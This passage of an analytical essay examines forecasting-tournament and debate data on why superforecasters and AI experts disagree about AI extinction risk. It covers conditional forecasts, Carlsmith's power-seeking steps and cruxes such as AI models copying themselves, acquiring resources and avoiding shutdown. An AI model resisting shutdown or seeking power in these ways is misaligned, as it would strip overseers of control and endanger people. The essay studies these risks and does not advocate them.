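The same pattern could also come from specialists' enthusiasm for their own fields. The "experts" in the table are climate specialists, while those in the AI results are AI specialists. The tournament had only about nine climate experts and 32 AI experts. People who choose a field may tend to expect a lot from it, which would explain the gaps without any special caution among the superforecasters. If the AI specialists were as cautious as the superforecasters about hydrogen prices, enthusiasm for one's own field would be the better explanation.

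Two questions are also a small sample, and the institute singled them out because the results were surprising. The results make it less likely that scaling skepticism is the whole explanation, but they don't establish that the forecasters had a normalcy prior.

### Other catastrophes

Superforecasters gave most disasters lower odds than experts did, not just those involving AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction from nuclear war, the median was 0.5% among nuclear experts and 0.07% among superforecasters. This sevenfold gap is almost as large as the eightfold gap for AI, and differing views of language models can't explain much of a disagreement about nuclear war.

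Superforecasters and specialists agreed about natural dangers such as asteroids and solar flares, and both put the chance that one of these would end humanity by 2100 at about 0.004%. Karger had expected that specialists might be more worried about everything, and took the agreement as evidence against this. It also counts against the idea that superforecasters automatically give lower numbers to spectacular events, since an asteroid impact is spectacular. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, nearly twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, so they did not save their lowest numbers for the deadliest technologies.

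Astral Codex Ten described a similar pattern. The groups gave close answers to the easier questions, about global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, but they disagreed about global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, where no past cases could settle the question.

Either distrust of multi-step arguments or a normalcy prior would produce this pattern. People need multi-step arguments only when they have no record to consult. A prior matters less as data accumulate, so two people with different priors can reach the same estimate of asteroid risk, where the record of impacts covers millions of years, and remain far apart on AI. The climate technology forecasts are slight evidence for the normalcy prior over distrust of arguments, since forecasting next year's hydrogen price doesn't depend on a long chain of argument.

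But a general disposition probably doesn't explain the whole AI gap. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe from any cause was 20% and the superforecasters' was 9%, a ratio of about two. The ratio for a catastrophe caused by AI was between five and six. If a general disposition accounted for a factor of two on every subject, a further factor of two or three would be specific to AI. The extinction figures are evidence against an AI-specific factor, since the ratios for nuclear and AI extinction are nearly equal. But people estimate very small probabilities like these badly, so the catastrophe figures deserve more weight.

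### Risk estimates that rise and fall together

Tournament participants who gave higher odds of disaster from AI also tended to give higher odds of disaster from pathogens and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute called these correlations high in its 2023 announcement of the results, but gave no coefficients there.

This is good evidence that a common influence affects risk estimates. Karger suggested that the influence is a belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. Someone who trusts governments and societies to contain a crisis will expect them to contain most kinds of crisis. Karger acknowledged that the data cannot separate this belief from plain optimism or pessimism.

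The dangers may also be connected. A person who expects AI to help terrorists design pathogens, or to destabilize relations between nuclear powers, has reason to raise all three estimates. The correlation would then come from a specific belief about AI rather than a general outlook.

Neither explanation requires a link to forecasts of AI progress, and trust in the world's resilience would lower only the risk estimates. Separate causes fit the tournament's results better than a single disposition does, because risk estimates on different subjects were correlated, while the most and least worried participants made similar short-run forecasts. On this reading, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress and gave low estimates of extinction risk for largely different reasons.

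### Near and distant forecasts

Karger and colleagues found in 2025 that forecasters strongly concerned about AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. A common cause that acted equally on both kinds of forecast would have made their short-range forecasts particularly extreme too.

They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they can't soon be proved wrong. Forecasts for 2024 could be checked within two years, but those for 2100 can't be checked for decades. If this is right, the long-range forecasts are less disciplined than the short-range ones and reflect more of what people already believed.

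Compound growth could produce the same pattern without any bias. Suppose one person thinks some measure of AI capability doubles every two years and another thinks it doubles every three. Their forecasts differ by about 26% after two years and by a factor of about 8,000 after 78 years. Karger similarly told Rodriguez and Harris that near the start of a curve, it is hard to tell whether it will stay flat or grow exponentially. People could therefore agree about 2024 and still disagree deeply about the rest of the century, so the short-run AI questions are a weak measure of what people believe about the pace of AI.

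The gap between superforecasters and experts widened on questions about AI's effects on the world. The experts' median forecast for when an AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers was 2038, and the superforecasters' was 2050. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Superforecasters could accept that AI will write popular novels and still doubt that it will transform the economy. That view is closer to an expectation that society will carry on much as before than to skepticism about the technology. The four AI tests that have resolved provide little evidence about whether that expectation is right.

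### Predicting what others will say

On the long-run questions, participants earned rewards for predicting other people's answers, and those who did this best gave lower odds of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' answers gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole.

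Less worried forecasters may have predicted other people's forecasts better without being more perceptive. Karger and colleagues also found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. People often assume that others think as they do, and this produces a larger error for someone with an unusually high estimate. Suppose the answer to predict is 3%. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% and assumes others agree misses by 17 percentage points, while someone who thinks it is one in a million and assumes the same misses by only 3. This gives less worried forecasters an advantage if the scoring rule measures error in percentage points.

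The accuracy results support this explanation. Forecasters who were more accurate on the 38 resolved questions did not tend to give lower risk estimates, as would be expected if a talent for forecasting explained both good predictions of other people's answers and low risk estimates.

### Who took part

The experts were more than four times as likely as the superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup. Many people who attend those meetups both follow AI closely and worry about extinction. Recruiting experts through that network could by itself produce higher forecasts of both AI progress and extinction risk. The superforecasters' forecasts would then look low on both by comparison, even if the superforecasters had no unusual disposition.

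Selection also affected the superforecasters. Three told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Karger also thought some of the most worried experts may have stayed away to spend the time reducing the dangers. Both kinds of refusal would have made the gap in risk estimates smaller than in the wider populations. Recruitment through effective altruism would have made it larger, and nobody knows which effect was stronger.

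Selection can distort correlations within a group as well. Suppose experts were unlikely to volunteer for the four-month tournament unless they expected rapid AI progress or feared extinction. Volunteers who expected little progress would then mostly be people with high extinction estimates. This would lower the correlation between expected progress and extinction estimates among volunteers, and could hide a positive correlation among AI specialists in general.

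A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that personality connects the two issues. The reader thought experts who commit to a long and unusual project may be more open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The reader also thought a tendency to see the world as dangerous could explain why people agreed about the short run but disagreed about extinction, and proposed giving all participants a standard personality test.

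### How the questions were worded

The public survey shows how much an extinction estimate can depend on how researchers ask for it. When asked for a percentage, the median member of the public gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The researchers then listed the odds of eight to ten other unlikely events, and the same people's median fell to one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the lowest odds from the list, several people chose the lowest that remained. Some may have meant only "very unlikely" and chosen a number that seemed to express it.

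If tournament participants did this to a lesser degree, their extinction estimates would be noisier than the reliability of 0.8 assumed above implies, and a real link with AI progress forecasts would be even harder to detect. A person who writes 1% for "very unlikely" would also probably do so for AI, pathogens and nuclear war alike, while someone else writes 0.01% each time, so risk estimates would correlate across subjects even if the two people had the same beliefs. Forecasts of a test score or a date would not have this problem, because nobody has to express them as a tiny probability.

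## How extinction estimates change when advanced AI is assumed

The tournament's correlations could not show whether doubts about AI progress caused low extinction estimates. If those doubts were the cause, superforecasters asked to assume that AGI arrives should give extinction estimates close to the experts'.

The organizers asked them to do so in a closing survey between November 2022 and February 2023, so some answers probably came before the release of ChatGPT and some after. People answered alone and received no reward for accuracy.

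Respondents first assumed AGI and then transformative AI, defined by a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year.

| Assumption | Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 | |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 | 18% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% | 3 | 50% |
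| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 61% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 | 77% |

The first row shows only the survey respondents' answers from the tournament, which is why its figures are lower than the full groups' medians of 0.38% and 3%. The other rows come from 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts.

### Measuring the gap on a log scale

Superforecasters raised their extinction estimate more than fourfold when they assumed AGI, and experts tripled theirs. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' therefore fell from 8.9 to 6, but the gap between them grew from about 1.8 to 5 percentage points. Whether the groups moved closer together depends on which measure is used.

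Ratios suit the question better. If nearly all the risk comes from AGI, the extinction risk is the chance that AGI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. The ratio between the groups' risks is then the product of two ratios, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln(ratio of total risks) = ln(ratio of chances that AGI arrives) + ln(ratio of dangers once it has arrived)

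The left side is ln 8.9, or 2.18. Assuming AGI takes away the arrival term and leaves ln 6, or 1.79. The share removed is

1 − (ln 6 / ln 8.9) ≈ 0.18.

The same calculation for transformative AI gives 1 − (ln 3 / ln 8.9), or about 0.50.

The organizers, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, described a rise from 0.38% to 1% among superforecasters. They were comparing the whole group's tournament forecast with the survey respondents' later answer. Starting from the full groups' medians instead of the respondents' would lower the two shares slightly, to 13% and 47%.

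### When the two groups expected such AI

Participants also forecast when advanced AI would arrive, under several definitions. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would say that AGI exists. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median forecasts and how many people contributed to each.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | People answering |
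|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% | 27–32 and 5 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 27–32 and 5 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 27–32 and 5 |
| Median date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 32–34 and 9 |
| AGI by 2070 (closing survey) | 13% | 20% | 78 and 23 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (closing survey) | 3.75% | 15% | 78 and 23 |
| 15% growth in a year by 2100 (tournament) | 2.75% | 25% | 34 and 5 |
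| 15% growth in a year by 2100 (closing survey) | 3% | 5% | 78 and 23 |

The experts' probability that Bostrom would say AGI exists was nine times the superforecasters' for 2030, about twice for 2050 and 1.2 times for 2100. The groups disagreed much more about how soon AGI would come than about whether it would come this century. However, the experts' 9% for 2030 is the median of only five answers.

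The superforecasters' median date of 2060 for advanced AI is compatible with their 13% for AGI by 2070 because the question about advanced AI set a lower bar. It required one system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. A system could meet these requirements without putting most people out of work.

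The 20.5% forecast that Bostrom will judge AGI to exist by 2050 is harder to reconcile with the 13% forecast for AGI by 2070. Different people answered the two questions, and Bostrom might count a system as AGI even if it could not fully substitute for human labor. Even within the closing survey, only about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years.

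### Why the definition matters so much

Assuming that an event will happen can remove only the disagreement about whether it will. Under the log decomposition, the ratio between the two groups' extinction estimates should therefore shrink by a factor equal to the ratio between their forecasts of the event. The groups put AGI by 2070 at 13% and 20%, a ratio of 1.5, and when they assumed AGI, the ratio between their extinction estimates also shrank by a factor of 1.5, from 8.9 to 6. The match is rougher for transformative AI. The experts' 15% was four times the superforecasters' 3.75%, but with that assumption the ratio between their extinction estimates shrank by a factor of 3.

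The difference between the 18% and the 50% comes entirely from the experts, who put extinction by 2100 at 6% after AGI and 3% after transformative AI. Superforecasters put it at 1% in both cases. An expert who fears that AI might kill everyone soon after becoming capable enough could be partly reassured by a year of 15% growth, but not by AGI alone, because the growth would mean that the economy had survived long enough to boom. With 23 experts, the drop could also be due to chance.

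The groups' disagreement about transformative AI does not seem to come from different forecasts of computing costs or spending. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports the results of putting participants' forecasts of such quantities into a model from the research group Epoch AI. The superforecasters' inputs produced a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and the experts' inputs produced 65%. When asked directly for the probability, the superforecasters said 3.75% and the experts, this time from all fields, said 16%.

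The model contains other assumptions that the participants never endorsed, so 53% is not the superforecasters' implicit forecast. But they must have doubted some step between cheap computing and 15% economic growth in a year. They may have doubted that more computing power would produce AGI, which is scaling skepticism, or that AGI would produce that much growth. Their direct answers suggest both doubts, since they gave AGI a 13% probability and the growth less than a third of that.

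### Do the numbers fit together?

Some of these forecasts are inconsistent. Superforecasters gave 15% growth a median 3.75% chance of happening by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, although anything that has happened by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts' medians were 15% and 5%. If the same people answered both questions, some of them must have contradicted themselves, because if everyone's figure for 2100 were at least as high as their figure for 2070, the median would be too.

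One possible reason is that the 2070 question used the words "transformative AI", while the 2100 question mentioned only economic growth. The experts' median for essentially the same event was 5%, 15% or 25%, depending on how and when the organizers asked. The 50% share therefore depends on an assumption whose likelihood the experts had not settled.

The AGI figures are more consistent with each other. For superforecasters, a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 times a 1% chance of extinction if it arrives by then gives 0.13%. The remaining 0.095 percentage points of their total must come from the 87% chance that AGI has not arrived by 2070, which implies an extinction risk of about 0.11% in that case. For experts, 20% times 6% gives 1.2%, and the rest of their total implies a 1% risk without AGI by 2070. Both implied risks cover cases where AGI arrives between 2071 and 2100, so neither is absurd.

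However, these futures supply about 40% of each group's total risk, and the log decomposition ignored them. A more careful calculation gives superforecasters the experts' odds of AGI by 2070 and leaves their other beliefs alone:

0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.11% ≈ 0.29%.

Their estimate rises from 0.225% to only 0.29%, which closes about 11% of the log gap.

For transformative AI, the same substitution raises the superforecasters' estimate to 0.32% and closes about 15% of the gap. By the groups' own numbers, only around a fifth of the extinction risk lies in futures where the economy takes off by 2070. The 50% figure measures how much closer the groups are in those futures, and it is much larger than the share of the original disagreement that came from superforecasters' doubts that the economy would take off.

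### Adding another century

The gaps are narrowest in the rows for 2200, where respondents had to both assume advanced AI and consider an extra hundred years. The survey results include no estimate for 2200 without that assumption, so they cannot show how much of the narrowing from 8.9 to 2.3 came from the assumption alone.

The two rows that assume AGI differ only in that one covers an extra century. The longer period reduces the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' from 6 to 2.3. This removes another 43% of the original gap on a log scale, more than twice as much as assuming AGI did. Superforecasters tripled their estimate, from 1% to 3%, while experts raised theirs only from 6% to 7%. If humanity survives to 2100, the medians imply an extinction risk over the following century of 2% for superforecasters and about 1% for experts.

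The superforecasters were therefore no less worried than the experts about the 22nd century. They seem to have expected the danger to arrive later or build up more slowly, as people would if they assumed the world changes slowly. Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar narrowing of the gap between groups in their 2023 debate, where skeptics put the chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years at 30% and worried participants put it at 40%.

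The estimates for 2100 also depend on when each group imagines AGI arriving, because "by 2070" leaves the year open. Suppose experts imagined it arriving in 2045 and superforecasters in 2060, and both thought it equally dangerous in each year after it arrived. Experts would then be counting 55 dangerous years before 2100 and superforecasters 40. The experts' risk estimate would be almost 1.4 times as high, which would account for about 15% of the gap between the groups' estimates on a log scale. Some of the disagreement left after assuming AGI could therefore still be about the pace of progress.

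### How far to trust the estimates

Respondents to the closing survey estimated "the probability of human extinction" given AGI. Unlike the tournament question, the survey question did not name AI as the cause or mention the threshold of 5,000 survivors. Respondents who read the question literally would have counted extinction from nuclear war or pandemics, and might have excluded a disaster that left a few thousand survivors.

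The answers assuming AGI, 1% and 6%, are the same as the medians that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for extinction from any cause with no assumption about AI. If respondents read the question literally, assuming AGI may not have changed their estimates, and it did not narrow the gap between them.

The organizers presented the answers as estimates of AI risk, and after four months of discussing AI, most respondents probably understood them that way. If the experts' 3% estimate after transformative AI covered extinction from any cause, it would imply that an AI-driven boom halves the total extinction risk, which few of them are likely to have believed. This argument isn't decisive, because the any-cause figures come from experts in every field, while the survey's figures come from AI experts.

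Rounding is another weakness. The superforecasters' conditional medians are the whole numbers 1% and 3%, while their starting estimate has three decimal places. If the typical superforecaster had written 0.7% instead of rounding up to 1%, the gap after assuming AGI would have been 8.6, almost as large as before. The experts' median comes from 23 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs roughly from the seventh-lowest to the seventh-highest, which covers about half the group.

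Medians also need not obey the probability formula even when every individual does, because the person with the middle answer on one question may be far from the middle on the next. A separate panel shows how large the discrepancy can be. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to assess an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had divided the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their medians from May 2023:

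| Step, given the earlier ones | Superforecasters | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible | 80% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 90% | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder | 58% | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 25% | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 5% | 40% |
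| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the six individual steps gives about 0.2%, but their median for all six together was 1%, five times as high. An error of that size could hide the whole effect of assuming AGI in the closing survey, where the ratio between the groups changed by a factor of only 1.5.

Even with perfect data, a conditional forecast shows which of a person's beliefs go together, which can differ from how the person would react if the event happened. A superforecaster asked to assume AGI by 2070 probably imagines the version they find most plausible, perhaps a gradual arrival in the 2060s after decades of regulation. If AGI actually came in 2030, the same person would learn how suddenly it had come and how well its makers controlled it. They would also learn that their forecasts had been badly wrong,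 which might make them trust their other reassuring judgments less. Rosenberg and colleagues later used events that would be settled before 2030, so that people could check whether forecasters changed their minds.

### What the remaining gap could mean

Experts still gave extinction six times the superforecasters' odds when both groups assumed AGI, and three times their odds when both assumed transformative AI. Doubt that AGI would arrive therefore cannot be the main reason for the superforecasters' low estimates, because assuming AGI would then have removed most of the gap.

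The gap that remains between low extinction estimates and the experts' when advanced AI is assumed could reflect either a general doubt about dramatic change (a normalcy prior) or a separate judgment about danger. Under that assumption, someone who doubts all dramatic change and someone who already expects AGI by 2050 but trusts governments to contain it would both raise their extinction estimates somewhat but stay well below the experts.

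Forecasts from Good Judgment's panel lend some support to the view that people judge AI progress and extinction risk separately. Its superforecasters gave higher odds than Carlsmith to the first three steps, including the one about capability, yet their overall estimate was 1% against Carlsmith's 5%. They disagreed with Carlsmith about whether AI would do enormous damage and whether people would permanently lose control. A strong prior that the world will stay normal should have lowered their odds for the first step too. However, the panel made its final forecasts after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when powerful AI had become easier to imagine, and this comparison is with only one philosopher, who was already worried about AI.

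Differing forecasts of AI progress may still cause part of the remaining gap in risk estimates, because a forecaster can accept that AGI will arrive and still doubt that AI will ever far surpass people.

Individual answers would show better than medians whether low AGI forecasts and low extinction estimates share a cause or come from separate judgments. They would show whether the superforecasters who thought AGI least likely also gave the lowest extinction risk when they assumed AGI.

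## What two months of debate between skeptics and concerned researchers showed

The Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to debate AI risk for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Half were skeptics, mostly superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, and half were worried about AI. They had to look for cruxes, which were events, mostly before 2030, that would change their estimates of the danger. If the skeptics' low estimates rested on doubts about AI progress, signs of rapid progress should have been among their top cruxes.

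Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They published a version in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

### Who debated and what changed

In the tournament, each of the 11 skeptics had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction and had written good reasons for the forecast. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the organizers wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and recruited AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

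Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median skeptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics had extra reading on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, participants had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarize the other's view.

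The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, a development outside the debate. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error.

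In a closing questionnaire, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. The difficulty of killing the last survivors probably wasn't either, because when the organizers asked about AI killing 60% of humanity within five years, the median was still 1% among skeptics and 32% among concerned researchers.

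Two skeptics gave reasons that fit mediation, since both had changed their minds about AI progress and adjusted their risk estimates slightly to match. One raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.10% to 0.12%, partly because they had become less sure how AI would develop and so more open to superintelligence being built. The other lowered theirs from 3% to 2%, partly because new regulation seemed likely to make the technology stagnate.

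### How to measure a crux

The organizers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on 37 of them. The one that brought the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. METR, formerly called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

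Yael, an alias for one of the concerned participants, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and the chance of such a finding at 31.5%. With the finding, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5%. The organizers didn't ask for the estimate without it, because the other numbers determine it. Today's estimate has to equal the weighted average of the two possible later ones:

0.229 = 0.315 × 0.305 + 0.685 × *x*, so *x* ≈ 0.194.

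Value of information measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. It uses a scoring rule that gives forecasters the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. If *r* is the better-informed probability, someone who moves to it from *p* can expect to gain

*D*(*r*, *p*) = *r* ln(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)).

For Yael, *D* is about 0.0153 if METR reports the finding and 0.0036 if it doesn't. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

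0.315 × 0.0153 + 0.685 × 0.0036 ≈ 0.0073.

Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.538 to Yael on the same scale. That is the most any question could be worth to her, and this crux provides about 1.35% of it. For Blake, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.20% and would move only to 0.22% or 0.196%, the crux provides about 0.01% of the maximum.

Value of discrimination measures how much closer two people expect to be once they know the answer. Blake and Yael are 22.7 percentage points apart. The gap would grow to about 30.3 points if METR reported the finding and shrink to 19.2 if it didn't. Blake gives the finding a 15% chance, and the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds corresponds to about 22%. The expected gap is then

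0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

or about 5% less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the gap with logarithms instead of percentage points and get 5.35%. Blake and Yael were the median pair on this measure among the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant. For 49 of those pairs, some version of this question was the best crux before 2030.

In percentage points, all of the expected convergence comes from the case where METR does not find these abilities, which would reassure Yael. So the best near-term crux would narrow the gap mostly by lowering the concerned group's estimates, and it does little to explain why the skeptics' estimates are so low.

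### Progress in AI capabilities was a weak crux

The table gives each group's median probability for several events, and its median estimate of the risk of catastrophe if each event happens. When no event was assumed, the concerned group's initial estimate of the risk was 250 times the skeptics'.

| Event (by 2030 unless noted) | Chance, skeptics | Chance, concerned | Risk if it happens, skeptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Ratio of risks |
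|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 65% | 0.12% | 25% | 208 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software, unasked | 2% | 10% | 0.21% | 30% | 143 |
| A robot assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 5% | 20% | 0.20% | 25% | 125 |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 2% | 43% | 0.50% | 26% | 52 |
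| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 1% | 25% | 1.0% | 25% | 25 |
| AI heavily influences an election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 2% | 1.0% | 20% | 20 |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% | 13 |

The skeptics expected slightly more from AI in coding and mathematics than the concerned group did. The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list and the Millennium Prize problems. The median skeptic put the risk at only 0.12% if AI solved one of these problems.

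None of the assumptions in the data brings the groups' risk estimates together, whereas under pure mediation the estimates would converge once both groups assumed the right advance in AI. On the log scale used for the tournament's closing survey, assuming any of the first four milestones removes between 3% and 13% of the gap. Assuming the METR finding removes about 42%, and assuming the two disasters removes about 53%.

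The skeptics were waiting for evidence that AI would behave dangerously, and further evidence of its abilities mattered little to them. Rosenberg and colleagues call events like the last three in the table "red flags" for the skeptics, because any one of them would greatly raise the skeptics' estimates of the risk. These events were still poor cruxes, because the skeptics thought them very unlikely.

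Both groups saw continued progress as part of the danger. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, the median skeptic's risk estimate would halve to 0.05%, and the concerned group's would fall to 10%. But the skeptics didn't think the progress they already expected would make a catastrophe likely.

These conditional estimates are rough. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on only four. They answered the METR question both ways, and the skeptics' median risk given the finding was 0.25% in the quick version and 1% in the long one. Given the two disasters, the concerned group's median was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the long one, so the disasters raised the group's estimate of the risk at first but slightly lowered it after more thought.

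### Why near-term cruxes could look too weak

If a skeptic's estimates are consistent, their current estimate of AI extinction risk is the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. This limits how much a skeptic at 0.1% can expect to change their mind. If *q* is the chance of moving to 1% or more, then *q* × 1% cannot exceed 0.1%, so *q* is at most 10%. The skeptic must therefore expect most near-term news to make little difference to their estimate.

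During the debate, one skeptic guessed that events over the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing their forecast, almost certainly upward. They realized the forecast must already be too low and multiplied it by ten.

The same arithmetic makes the coding result less informative than it looks. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and gives a milestone a 70% chance can't consistently put the risk above 0.14% if the milestone is reached, because 0.7 × 0.14% is already almost 0.1%. The skeptics' 0.12% is close to that maximum. Their low estimate already took good AI programmers into account, so it didn't depend on doubting that AI would learn to code. The maximum was higher for the less likely milestones, at 0.5% for the mathematics problem, 2% for the robot and 5% for self-improving software, but the skeptics went no higher than 0.21%.

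Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that 2030 is early in a forecast that runs to 2100, and that better questions may exist. They asked about one event at a time, so they don't know how much a skeptic's forecast would change if several surprising events happened together, as they probably would if AI progressed faster than expected.

The groups may also have interpreted the same question differently. If a question described an AI that resists shutdown, a concerned participant might imagine it defying a government, while a skeptic might imagine a laboratory demonstration that technically counts. When both groups estimated risk assuming such an event had happened, some of the remaining gap between their estimates may therefore have come from imagining different events.

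### Powerful AI by 2100, but human control until 2450

In a survey suggested by one participant, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance that "powerful AI" would arrive by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The survey defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists.

The survey also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

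The first result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the skeptics' risk estimates were low because they doubted scaling. People who doubted that AI would keep improving would not give machines a 90% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking. If this forecast were what kept their risk estimates low, the two groups' risk estimates should have been about equal.

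The 405-year gap is compatible with a narrower kind of scaling skepticism, which is doubt that scaling will lead to superintelligence. In their comments and in three follow-up interviews, skeptics said that the last 5% of tasks might be important and hard to automate, as with self-driving cars. They expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones. Two said that text alone would not take AI much further and that they would reconsider if models could learn from sensory data as people do. Some wrote that AI able to cause extinction would need a new conceptual breakthrough.

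The groups also disagreed about how fast AI would improve once it could do AI research. Kim, a skeptic, argued that many technologies help to improve themselves without causing explosive growth. Trucks carry truck parts, and computer chips help engineers design better chips. Kim also said that Google has enough money to hire more researchers but chooses not to, presumably because the returns are too low. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that a shortage of inventors has been the main limit on growth. Xander argued that digital researchers would be much cheaper than human ones, and that a company could add them far faster than humans can raise and train a new generation.

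This disagreement about AI progress affects the risk estimate. Differences in progress forecasts could therefore still explain part of the gap, but the important forecast would be how far and how fast AI surpasses people, which no test score from before 2025 measured. Doubt about superintelligence also can't account for all 405 years, because the question was about power as well as ability. A society might have very capable machines and keep them under control, or decide not to use them.

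### Fewer extremes in both directions

The same survey asked participants to divide their probability among several possible outcomes by 2100. In the median answers, the skeptics did more than move probability from disaster to success.

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| Widespread powerful AI, with well-being above 8 out of 10 | 13.5% | 38% |
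| Widespread powerful AI, with well-being from 4 to 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Widespread powerful AI, with well-being below 4 because people misuse it | 4% | 2% |
| Powerful AI exists but few people use it | 20.4% | 4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 10% | 12% |

The skeptics gave much lower odds than the concerned group to extinction and to a future in which AI makes well-being very high. They gave higher odds to futures in which well-being stays about where it is now, or in which powerful AI is developed but not deployed. Well-being here means people's average rating of their own lives in the median country, which was about 5.7 from 2020 to 2022.

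A normalcy prior would produce this pattern, because it lowers the odds of dramatic change for better or worse. Neither confidence that society can withstand shocks nor optimism would produce it, since both should make the best outcome more likely. One exception to the pattern is a miserable future caused by human misuse, which would also be a dramatic change but which the skeptics considered twice as likely as the concerned group did.

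The timing of the skeptics' forecasts also fits an expectation of slow change. For a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being, the skeptics' median probability was 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% between 2200 and 3023. The concerned group's medians for the same periods were 35%, 3% and 1%.

### Economic growth and a correlation of 0.72

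Across all 22 participants, forecasts of whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 had a correlation of 0.72 with estimates of AI risk. The tournament's published results had no comparable figure, so this correlation might seem to supply the missing evidence that people who expect less from AI also fear it less.

Most of the correlation probably comes from how the organizers chose the participants. They picked two groups that were far apart on risk, and the groups were also far apart on growth. The highest skeptic forecast for growth was 11.2% and the lowest concerned forecast was 15%. Suppose that growth and risk forecasts were unrelated *within* each group. The correlation across all 22 people would then be the correlation between growth and group membership multiplied by the correlation between risk and group membership. The published averages,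 ranges and individual estimates put these at roughly 0.82 and 0.73, so the result would be

0.82 × 0.73 ≈ 0.60.

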